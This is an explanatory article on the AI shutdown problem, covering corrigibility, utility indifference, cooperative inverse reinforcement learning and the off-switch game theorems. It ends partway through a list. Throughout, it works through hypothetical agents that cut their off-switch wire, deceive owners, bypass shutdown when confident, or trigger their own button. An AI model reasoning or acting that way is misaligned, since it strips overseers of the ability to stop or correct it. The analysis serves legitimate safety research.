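# Does uncertainty about human values make an AI accept shutdown? The objections of 2016–2018

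## The shutdown problem and the proposal to solve it with uncertainty

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when people tell it to, does nothing to block or provoke that instruction, and otherwise does useful work. Whoever runs an ordinary program can kill it, but a more capable agent might make plans that take its own off switch into account. Between 2014 and 2018, two research groups worked on this problem and disagreed about whether making the agent unsure what people want would solve it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had earlier put the shutdown problem into mathematical form, doubted that the approach would work.

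### Why a fixed goal is a reason to resist

Suppose a household robot has one goal, to bring its owner coffee. Its designers express the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number: 1 if the coffee arrives, 0 if it doesn't. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. There is an off switch by the kitchen door, and the robot estimates a 20% chance that the owner will press it before the coffee is ready. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8, and cutting its wire first has an expected utility of 1, so the robot cuts the wire.

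An AI can have a reason to resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the Berkeley paper at the centre of the dispute, makes this point with Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Understanding that its designers made a mistake doesn't help the robot accept correction either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a function $U$ and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, $U^*$. The agent still ranks its options by $U$, so it counts a switch to $U^*$ as a loss. A robot built to make coffee will still have that goal after it learns that its owner wanted tea all along. It even has a reason to hide what it is doing, because an owner who believes it is trying to make tea will leave it running.

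### Corrigibility and the four conditions

Soares and two colleagues at MIRI, with a co-author at Oxford, called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as correction. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it stays correctable even when it rewrites its own code or builds other agents.

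That is a description of good behaviour in general. To get something they could do mathematics on, they narrowed the question to a single shutdown button and asked what a utility function would have to achieve:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to press it.
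4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.

A fifth requirement is that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal, which rules out the trivial solution of a machine that does nothing. Later critics of the Berkeley proposal tested agents against the four numbered conditions.

An obvious design is to pay the agent, in utility, for shutting down. The trouble is the price. Soares and colleagues proved that with too low a payment the agent will accept some cost to keep people away from the button, and with too high a payment it will accept some cost to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, sets the payment so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. If $U_N$ is the normal utility function, $U_S$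 is one that rewards shutting down, and $a$ is the agent's first action, then after a press the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

An agent built this way will use no resources to change the odds of a press, but it will also use none to make sure that the machines it builds respond to the button, so condition 4 fails. The agent also plans as if no press will ever come, because the correction always gives it the value it would have expected without one. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. The agent values watching the coin at 5 and building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the coin has landed heads whenever the button stays unpressed. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks condition 3. Soares and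 colleagues thought some other form of reasoning might repair this second failure, but they considered the first closely tied to how the technique works, and they left the shutdown problem open.

### What it means for an agent to be unsure of its goal

Utility indifference leaves the agent certain about its goal and compensates it for stopping. The Berkeley group changed the goal instead. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay on the dispute, illustrates the change with an envelope. The owner writes down a utility function, locks it away in a sealed envelope, and tells the agent to maximise whatever is on the paper. The agent can't read the paper, so it works with a probability distribution over what might be written on it, and this distribution is its value uncertainty.

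Suppose the coffee robot is about to grind beans at six in the morning. It doesn't know whether the owner wants coffee now, which would give grinding a utility of +10, or wants to sleep, which would give it a utility of −10. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. The robot's prior, its probabilities before new evidence, is 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for sleep. The expected utility of grinding is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the robot should grind.

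Then the owner reaches for the off switch. The robot has a model of how people choose: someone who wants coffee reaches for the switch 10% of the time, by mistake, and someone who wants to sleep does so 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{reach}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21.$$

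The expected utility of grinding is now about −5.9. Shutting down scores 0, so by the robot's own reckoning shutting down is better.

Uncertainty alone did not produce that result. Before the owner moved, a robot certain that grinding was worth exactly 4 would have behaved the same way. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it is a standard fact about decision problems that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace the whole distribution with its average. Uncertainty starts to matter when the robot can observe something that reduces it, such as the owner's hand on the switch.

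The calculation also relied on inputs from the designers that the robot treated as certain. If they had entered +5 instead of −10 for grinding while the owner wants to sleep, the robot would still interpret the owner's gesture correctly and reach the same posterior, 0.21. But the expected utility of grinding would be about 6, and no amount of evidence that the owner wants to sleep could push it below 5. If the robot's prior gave sleep a probability of zero, the posterior would also be zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. An error in the model of human choice can also keep the robot grinding. If the robot assumes that the owner is equally likely to reach in both cases, it will stay at 0.7 and go on grinding. These are all cases of misspecification, an error in the prior, the reward function or the model of human choice that lies outside what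 the agent is uncertain about.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

For the envelope idea to work, something has to connect the hidden paper to things the agent can observe. Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to make the connection. The agent watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make those actions sensible. (A reward function scores each step, where a utility function scores outcomes as a whole; for present purposes the difference is small.)

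Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults with standard inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches a person get coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to maximize the person's reward. The second fault is more fundamental. The standard method assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if unobserved, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from them will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

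Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players, a person (H in the papers) and an agent (R). Both receive the same reward at every step, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, on what each of them does, and on a parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the person cares about. The person knows $\theta$ from the start, while the agent has only a prior over it and must learn the rest from what the person does. In each round, both see the state and act, and each sees the other's action. The parameter stays fixed, so the person's values don't change during the game.

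An example in the paper shows where the cooperation comes from. A person and an agent make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1 - \theta$ each. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person's true $\theta$ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, and the agent starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the person makes two staples, an agent that assumes they are just making what they like best concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, averages over that range to get 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 of reward in the first round, but the agent infers that they are close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because the reward is shared, the person benefits from teaching the agent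 and needs no separate instruction to do so. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that this incentive to behave informatively is the reason for the word "cooperative".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the agent's behaviour depends only on the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. Given the current state, the person's past actions affect such an agent's behaviour only through what they have taught it about $\theta$. Researchers later called this family of games "assistance games", with CIRL as the simplest case.

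### The proposal

*The Off-Switch Game* adds an off switch to this framework. It proposes that an agent will accept correction if it knows it may be wrong about values and thinks the person knows better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for a single round with a perfectly rational person. In the literature that followed, "deference" means leaving the decision to the person when the agent could act on its own.

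The off-switch paper differs from the earlier work in what pressing the button means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the button in *Corrigibility* to lightning, which strikes with some probability unrelated to whether the agent's plan is good. An agent that regards shutdown in this way can at best be indifferent to it. In CIRL, the person presses the switch for a reason, and that reason is relevant to what the agent is trying to maximise. In a later interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described the two papers as very similar models with different assumptions about the agent's beliefs, since the agent in *Corrigibility* cannot acquire more information about utility. He added that the off-switch paper grew out of both *Corrigibility* and Russell's experience of debating AI risk with colleagues who kept replying that people could always turn the machine off.

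Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function and dismissed it in two paragraphs. They described an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to be able to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The example is deliberately crude and has no counterpart to CIRL's shared reward, so it does not refute the later proposal. But the agent has the same fault as the robot that scores a disturbed sleeper at +5. In both cases, the programmers made a mistake in the rule that turns evidence into values, and the agent is not uncertain about that rule.

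The main works in the dispute appeared within about three years:

- October 2014: MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a notice on the institute's website, announced *Corrigibility*, which its authors presented at a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January.
- June 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published CIRL. *The Off-Switch Game* followed later that year, and they revised it in 2017.
- May 2017: Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, moved from a single decision to a series of orders and asked how often an agent that learns from orders should follow them.
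- 2017: Wängberg and colleagues reanalysed the off-switch game with the tools of game theory, paying particular attention to people who make mistakes.
- Around 2017: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on a site for explanatory articles, that an uncertain agent may prefer to stay on and learn. The exact date is uncertain, but Yudkowsky describes the state of research "as of 2017".
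- September 2017, revised in 2018: Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with support from MIRI, examined agents whose reward function contains an error, and tried utility indifference as a repair.

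## The off-switch game: why an uncertain agent would let a person switch it off

The off-switch game reduces deference to a single decision. An agent has a plan, a person can stop it, and the agent moves first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant the game as an abstract model, like the prisoner's dilemma, of messier situations with many people, many machines, deception or physical force. They expected its main lesson, that an agent should be unsure how good its actions are, to hold in those situations too.

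### Three moves and their payoffs

Suppose a household robot is considering clearing out its owner's study. Let $U$ be the value to the owner of a cleared study, compared with a robot that switches off and leaves the room alone. The owner knows $U$ but can't write down the whole utility function behind it, so the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. It can do one of three things:

- Act ($a$). It clears the study without giving the owner a say. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
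- Wait ($w(a)$). It tells the owner the plan and leaves the switch working. The owner then allows the plan or switches the robot off.
- Switch itself off ($s$).

Robot and owner receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Owner presses the switch | Owner allows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The zeros don't mean that shutdown is worthless, only that the game measures everything else relative to it.

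The robot gets to choose whether the owner can stop it because, as Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan, a model of the incentive to accept oversight has to include an option without oversight. The third move rules out a trivial solution. Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that a designer could otherwise build an agent whose goal is in effect to be off, and give only the person the means to turn it off. That agent would protect its off switch but would be useless for anything else.

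Now let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the owner allows the plan when its value is $U$. Waiting has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)U]$, acting has one of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and switching off gives 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the gap between waiting and the better of the other two moves:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the robot waits. If it is negative, the robot acts or switches itself off, whichever has the higher expected value. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity is also

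$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[-U(1-\pi(U))],\;\; \mathbb{E}[U\,\pi(U)]\,\}.$$

The first term is the gain from waiting rather than acting. It equals the harm the owner prevents by pressing the switch, minus the good they prevent by pressing it when they shouldn't. The second term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off.

### Theorem 1: a rational person

A rational owner allows the plan when $U$ is zero or more and presses the switch when $U$ is negative. *The Off-Switch Game* proves (Theorem 1) that with such an owner $\Delta$ is never negative, and is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

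The proof is short. With a rational owner, waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it isn't, which is $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs preserves both inequalities, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0, and $\Delta \geq 0$. If the robot gives some probability to $U<0$, waiting does strictly better than acting, because the owner will stop the plan in those cases. If it also gives some probability to $U>0$, waiting does strictly better than switching off. The size of the incentive is

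$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

Suppose the papers on the study floor are probably rubbish. With probability 0.8, clearing them out is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.2, the owner still needs them and clearing them out is worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the owner allows the plan in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The incentive to wait is 8 − 4 = 4, which equals the expected harm that the owner's veto prevents, 0.2 × 20.

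The robot does not have to be very unsure to wait. If it is 99% confident that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so it still waits, though the advantage is only 0.2.

Whether the owner presses the switch depends on $U$. Suppose instead that a fault in the switch turns the robot off 20% of the time, whatever is on the floor. That is as often as the rational owner would press it, but waiting is now worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The robot gets 4 by acting, so it would bypass the switch.

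*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets the problem up differently from *The Off-Switch Game*. A person communicates a preference to the robot, and the robot estimates the person's utilities from that signal. In this setup too, a robot that faces a fully rational person never disables its switch.

### The link to the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it, as Torsell puts it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell traces a version of the argument to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. An agent with free evidence can always do what it would have done without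 it, so the evidence can't make it worse off in expectation. If some possible observation would change its decision, the agent expects to gain. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the owner's decision, from which the robot learns whether $U$ is positive or negative.

Good's agent looks at the evidence and then chooses for itself, whereas the robot that waits leaves the choice to its owner. This makes no difference if the owner is rational, because a robot that had learned the sign of $U$ would have picked the same option. But if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, leaving the choice to them can hurt the robot, while watching them still can't, as long as the robot is free to disregard what it sees.

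Good's theorem also depends on several conditions. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), these include that gathering evidence doesn't itself lower the agent's payoff, "dynamic consistency" (the agent later carries out the plans it now makes) and "act-state independence" (the agent's choice of action doesn't change how likely the possible states of the world are). Act-state independence can fail in games, where one player's move may affect what another does. It holds in the off-switch game because the owner's preferences are fixed before the robot moves, and asking the owner doesn't change them.

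In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth doubts that AI agents will satisfy the conditions and gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning at all. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but real systems might follow some other rule. The objection therefore challenges predictions about real systems based on the theorem, not the proof itself.

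### Corollary 1: an agent that is certain

The other half of the argument concerns an agent with no uncertainty. Suppose the robot is sure that $U$ equals some number $u$. There is nothing left to average over, and the definition of $\Delta$ reduces to $\pi(u)u - \max(u,0)$. If the plan is good, the robot compares waiting with acting. If the plan is bad, it compares waiting with switching off. So

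$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u > 0,\\ \;\;\,u\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

Neither line can be positive. The first is zero only if the owner is sure to allow a good plan, and the second only if the owner is sure to stop a bad one. This is Corollary 1: for an agent that is certain, waiting is optimal if and only if the person is rational. (The published equation has the two cases swapped, which would make $\Delta$ positive for a bad plan that the owner might stop. Hadfield-Menell prints them the right way round in the dissertation.)

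A robot that is certain of its plan's value gains nothing by waiting for its owner's approval. If it is certain that clearing the study is worth 4, and the owner lets good plans go ahead 90% of the time, waiting is worth 3.6, so the robot will not wait. With a perfect owner, waiting is also worth 4, and the robot is indifferent, much like an agent built with utility indifference.

An agent that knows exactly what a person wants may still need an off switch because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote, it may lack a fact that the person has. The robot might know precisely how much its owner would hate to lose the tax records, but not know that they are in the pile on the floor. In that case $U$ is still uncertain and Theorem 1 still applies, since the mathematics is the same whether the robot is unsure what the owner wants or unsure of something the owner knows about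 the world. Strictly speaking, the theorem requires an agent that can't tell whether its plan is good and a person who can, but not uncertainty about values.

### Theorem 2: a person who makes mistakes

Few people are rational in the sense of Theorem 1, and in some cases an agent clearly shouldn't defer. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to understand a problem with its driving or to respond sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the trouble is the toddler's limited reasoning, and that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

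To study the cases in between, they assume a "noisily rational" person, who chooses better options more often and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. As it approaches zero, the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, their decision approaches a coin toss. With $\beta = 5$, someone who faces a plan worth −1 wrongly allows it 45% of the time, but they wrongly allow a plan worth −20 only about 2% of the time. (In the dissertation, $\beta$ is the other way up, and a larger value means a more rational person.)

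They also assume that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution, a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean is its best guess about the plan, and the standard deviation measures how unsure it is. Let $C$ be the event that the person corrects the robot, which means that they override the robot's own best guess. If $\mu$ is positive, a correction is a press of the switch. If $\mu$ is negative, it is permission to go ahead with a plan that the robot would have dropped. Theorem 2 is then

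$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of $\pi$, or how much more likely the person is to allow a plan if it is slightly better.

The derivation uses a standard identity for the normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ from the right-hand side leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - \mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)])$, where $1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$ is the probability that the person presses the switch. If $\mu$ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$ equals $-|\mu|\Pr(C)$. The printed proof swaps these cases as well, but its final formula is right.

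The second term, $|\mu|\Pr(C)$, is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections had nothing to do with $U$, as with the faulty switch. It grows with the strength of the robot's opinion and with how often the person overrules the robot. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections do depend on $U$. It is large when the robot has a lot to learn (a high $\sigma$) and when the person's decision responds strongly to the plan's real value. For a noisily rational person, the average slope equals $\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]/\beta$. This is small if the person chooses almost at random or nearly always does the same thing.

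The bet on the study had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. The first three rows below come from putting a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation into the formula. In the last row, the mean is still 4, but the robot is almost sure of that value.

| Robot's uncertainty $\sigma$ | Person's noise $\beta$ | $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ | $\lvert\mu\rvert\Pr(C)$ | $\Delta$ (rounded) |
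|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | close to 0 | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| 12 | 5 | 3.74 | 1.57 | 2.16 |
| 12 | 20 | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.01 | 1.80 | −1.79 |

The last row describes the toddler in the car, who presses the switch about 45% of the time, almost regardless of how the car is driving. The car can therefore learn almost nothing from the toddler's choice. In the third row, the robot is very uncertain but still doesn't wait, because the person's choices contain too little information to make up for the mistakes. But if $\mu$ is exactly zero, the second term disappears and the robot waits for any noisily rational person, however noisy their choices are.

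An agent's confidence weakens its incentive to defer even when the person is perfectly rational. With a mean of 4, $\Delta$ falls from 3.05 to 0.33 to about seven millionths as the standard deviation falls from 12 to 4 to 1. Theorem 1 still holds, but when $\Delta$ is that small, a tiny loss from asking or a slight suspicion that the person might make a mistake is enough to change the agent's decision.

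The bell curve and the formula for mistakes keep the algebra simple. Wängberg and colleagues considered both assumptions typically unrealistic and dropped them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

### What too much uncertainty costs the designer

Designers might try to make an agent as uncertain as possible so that it defers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined how this would affect its usefulness. In their model, a designer programs a robot for a customer the designer has never met. The designer knows from market research how the value of the plan varies across customers, and the robot will also receive a noisy observation of how much this customer values it. A robot that uses Bayes' rule correctly weighs the market research and the observation by how reliable each is. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by telling it that the observation is noisier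 than it is.

Suppose the value of the plan has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12 across customers, and the noise in the observation also has a standard deviation of 12. The robot observes −20. It should weight the market research and the observation equally, which gives a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so it has good reason to think that this customer doesn't want the plan. If the designer triples the stated noise to 36, the robot gives the observation a weight of only one tenth. The mean is then 1.6 and the standard deviation 11.4, and the robot slightly favours the plan. With a rational customer, its incentive to wait rises from about 0.8 to 3.8, which makes it easier to correct, but only because it has largely ignored what it learned about the customer.

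Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the average value of the game to customers is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian calculation. Beyond that point, more uncertainty increases $\Delta$ and lowers the value. They concluded that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

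The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The owner can only approve or reject what the robot proposes, so the robot still has to find something worth proposing. Suppose one action is worth +10 to the owner and all the others are harmful. A robot that knows nothing about the owner picks an action at random, and a rational owner vetoes every harmful proposal. With two possible actions the robot is worth 5 on average, and with a hundred it is worth 0.1. The robot with a hundred actions is perfectly safe, but the owner nearly always switches it off. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, too, a given level of $\Delta$ means giving up more value as the number of actions grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that oversight will be harder to secure as an AI's decisions become more complex.

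Getting the uncertainty right is hard. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the inference methods of the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty a very advanced system would need. Building a current system as the solution to an assistance game would therefore not, on its own, meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Hadfield-Menell saw the theory mainly as a tool for analysis, which suggested that estimating uncertainty about utilities was worth heavy investment.

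### What the result depends on

Theorem 1 is correct, and its proof takes a few lines. The dispute is about how much of the world satisfies its premises, most of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built into the set-up of the game. There are six:

1. The agent and the person share a payoff. The robot has to count the owner's losses as its own. If it also received a private bonus of 25 for a tidy study, even the case that costs the owner 20 would leave the robot 5 ahead. Acting would be worth 29 to it and waiting 28, so it would not wait.

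2. The agent's beliefs are correct, both about $U$ and about how the person decides. The robot works out $\Delta$ from its own beliefs, and nothing in the game checks them. Suppose it is wrongly certain that the papers are rubbish, and it expects the owner to press the switch by mistake one time in a hundred. It will value waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10, clear the study, and destroy papers that the owner needs one time in five. The second of Neth's two reasons belongs here: an agent that does value learning might still not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

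3. The person is competent. They know whether the plan is good and they act on what they know. Good judgement isn't enough if the agent has information that the person lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later model from the same Berkeley centre, even an agent that assists a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown, because the two see different things.

4. The game lasts one round. Once the robot is off, there is no later task that it could have helped with, and nothing more for it to learn. Shutdown costs only the plan under discussion.

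5. Asking is free. The plan is worth as much after the owner has approved it as it would have been straight away, and the owner's time costs nothing. In the study, the robot would pay up to 4 to ask. At 99% confidence it would pay no more than 0.2.

6. The person's decision is the only source of information about their values. The robot can't read the owner's letters, watch other people or run a survey. Once it has decided to bypass the owner, it acts on what it already believes.

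The second and third premises are easy to confuse. The robot waits because it believes its owner is competent, whether or not that belief is true. A car that mistook a toddler for a rational adult would let the toddler switch it off. So the third premise, in the form that produces deference, is about the agent's model of people. Whether deference benefits the person depends on what the person is actually like.

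Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left several complications out of the model for later work, including a penalty for disabling the switch, a second person, and a person who is unsure what the robot is planning. They also intended to study sequences of decisions and the effects of a misspecified model.

In the version published in August 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the sixth premise an important limitation. They write that an agent with another source of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to go ahead with the plan or switch off. Yudkowsky's objection relies on this same move. Theorem 1 doesn't rule it out, because in the three-move game the robot can bypass the owner only by acting at once. An earlier version of the paper, probably the first one from November 2016, ends with a different concern. In it, they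 treat the person as the source of information about utility and plan to investigate whether the agent might manipulate that source, though they expect the link to the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead people about their own preferences.

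## When the person makes mistakes: the game-theoretic reanalysis

Theorem 1 assumes that the person never stops a good plan or allows a bad one. Theorem 2 lets the person make mistakes, but it covers only agents whose beliefs follow a bell curve, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied it to only one formula for human error. In June 2017, Tobias Wängberg, Mikael Böörs, Elliot Catt, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, of Linköping University and the Australian National University, set out to analyze the problem without assuming either the bell curve or that formula.

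*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* grew out of a workshop in a series that MIRI supported, but Wängberg and colleagues call the original Berkeley paper seminal and describe their results as extensions of it. They list four ways to make an agent accept shutdown. One is utility indifference. Another is ignorance, which means building an agent that can't learn that shutdown is possible. A third, "suicidality", gives the agent a preference for being off, so that it shuts itself down as soon as it can do damage. The fourth is uncertainty about the utility function, which they set out to understand better. A year later, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still listed both off-switch papers under uncertainty. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), which extends the game to several agents, does the same.

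### Two simplifying assumptions

In the study example, the robot thinks that clearing the room is worth either +10 or −20 to its owner. Replacing this belief with a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation lowers the robot's incentive to wait for a rational owner from 4 to 3.05, because the curve gives probability to values that the robot thinks are impossible.

The noisily rational formula is more restrictive because it links two kinds of mistake that need not be related. If an owner wrongly stops a plan worth +10 one time in ten, the formula implies that they wrongly allow a plan worth −20 only about one time in eighty. It can't describe a tired owner who approves almost everything, an anxious one who vetoes too much, or anyone who is wrong more often than right.

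The complaint applies to less of the original paper than its wording suggests. Theorem 1 holds for any beliefs the robot has. Theorem 2 requires those beliefs to follow a bell curve, but it works for any smooth relation between a plan's value and the chance that the person allows it. The definition of Δ, the robot's incentive to wait, requires neither the bell curve nor the smooth relation. The original paper did lack a simple rule for the robot's choice when its beliefs don't follow a bell curve.

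### A mistake as a reversed preference

Game theory studies players who choose what is best for them, so a player who sometimes picks the worse option doesn't fit the theory. Wängberg and colleagues therefore considered the original analysis not fully game-theoretic. They write that a person might choose badly because their preferences are inconsistent or because they can't process the data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading.

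The reanalysis treats each mistake as a correct decision by someone with the opposite preferences. The owner has only two options, allowing the plan and pressing the switch, so a mistake means choosing the one with the lower utility $u$. Someone who wanted to maximise $-u$ would make the same choice. An owner who chooses correctly with probability 0.9 therefore behaves like a perfectly rational player whose utility function is $u$ with probability 0.9 and $-u$ with probability 0.1.

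This relies on the person having only two options. With three, a person could mistakenly pick the second best, which no one maximising either $u$ or $-u$ would do.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call the setting artificial and the idea of a human who minimises utility counterintuitive. The model is odd as psychology, since an owner who misjudges a pile of papers isn't trying to lose them. For a single yes-or-no decision, though, this doesn't affect the robot's calculation, which depends only on the probability of each answer. It would matter if the same person answered many times. A robot could learn to do the opposite of what a consistent saboteur told it, but this wouldn't work with an owner who makes occasional slips. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot in this model never learns the person's preferences. That is a more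 serious limitation, because the model assumes the robot's beliefs about the plan and the person without explaining where they come from.

### Four subgames

The robot doesn't know what the plan is worth or whether the owner will choose correctly. Game theorists handle this kind of ignorance with the Harsanyi transformation, named after John Harsanyi. They add a player called Nature, which moves first and at random, and the other players' uncertainty becomes uncertainty about Nature's move. Wängberg and colleagues use the technique twice:

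1. Nature picks the value $U$ of the plan.
2. Nature picks the owner's type, which is either the true utility function or the reversed one.
3. The robot, which has seen neither move, acts, waits or switches itself off.
4. If the robot waited, the owner allows the plan or presses the switch.

Nature could pick any number for $U$, so the game could have infinitely many branches. An owner of a given type decides by the sign of $U$ alone, treating a plan worth 3 the same as a plan worth 300. Wängberg and colleagues therefore merge the branches into two groups, good plans ($U \geq 0$) and bad plans ($U < 0$). With two types of owner, this makes four subgames. In the table, a plan that goes ahead is worth +1 or −1 to the robot.

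| Plan | Owner's utility function | Owner's decision if asked | Robot's payoff from waiting | Best moves for a robot that knew all this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | True | Allows the plan | +1 | Act or wait |
| Good | Reversed | Presses the switch | 0 | Act |
| Bad | True | Presses the switch | 0 | Wait or switch itself off |
| Bad | Reversed | Allows the plan | −1 | Switch itself off |

The robot and the owner receive the same payoff when the owner has the true utility function. If the owner's utility function is reversed, the game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

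A robot that knew which subgame it was in could always do at least as well by choosing for itself as by waiting. Waiting can be strictly better only because the robot has to make one choice for all four subgames without knowing which it is in. To make that choice, it also needs to know how much is at stake, which the +1 and −1 don't measure.

### The condition for acting alone

In the model, five numbers determine what the robot does:

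- the probability that the plan is good, $P(U \geq 0)$
- the probability that the owner decides correctly about a good plan, $P(\text{correct} \mid U \geq 0)$
- the probability that the owner decides correctly about a bad plan, $P(\text{correct} \mid U < 0)$
- the average value of the plan if it is good, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0]$
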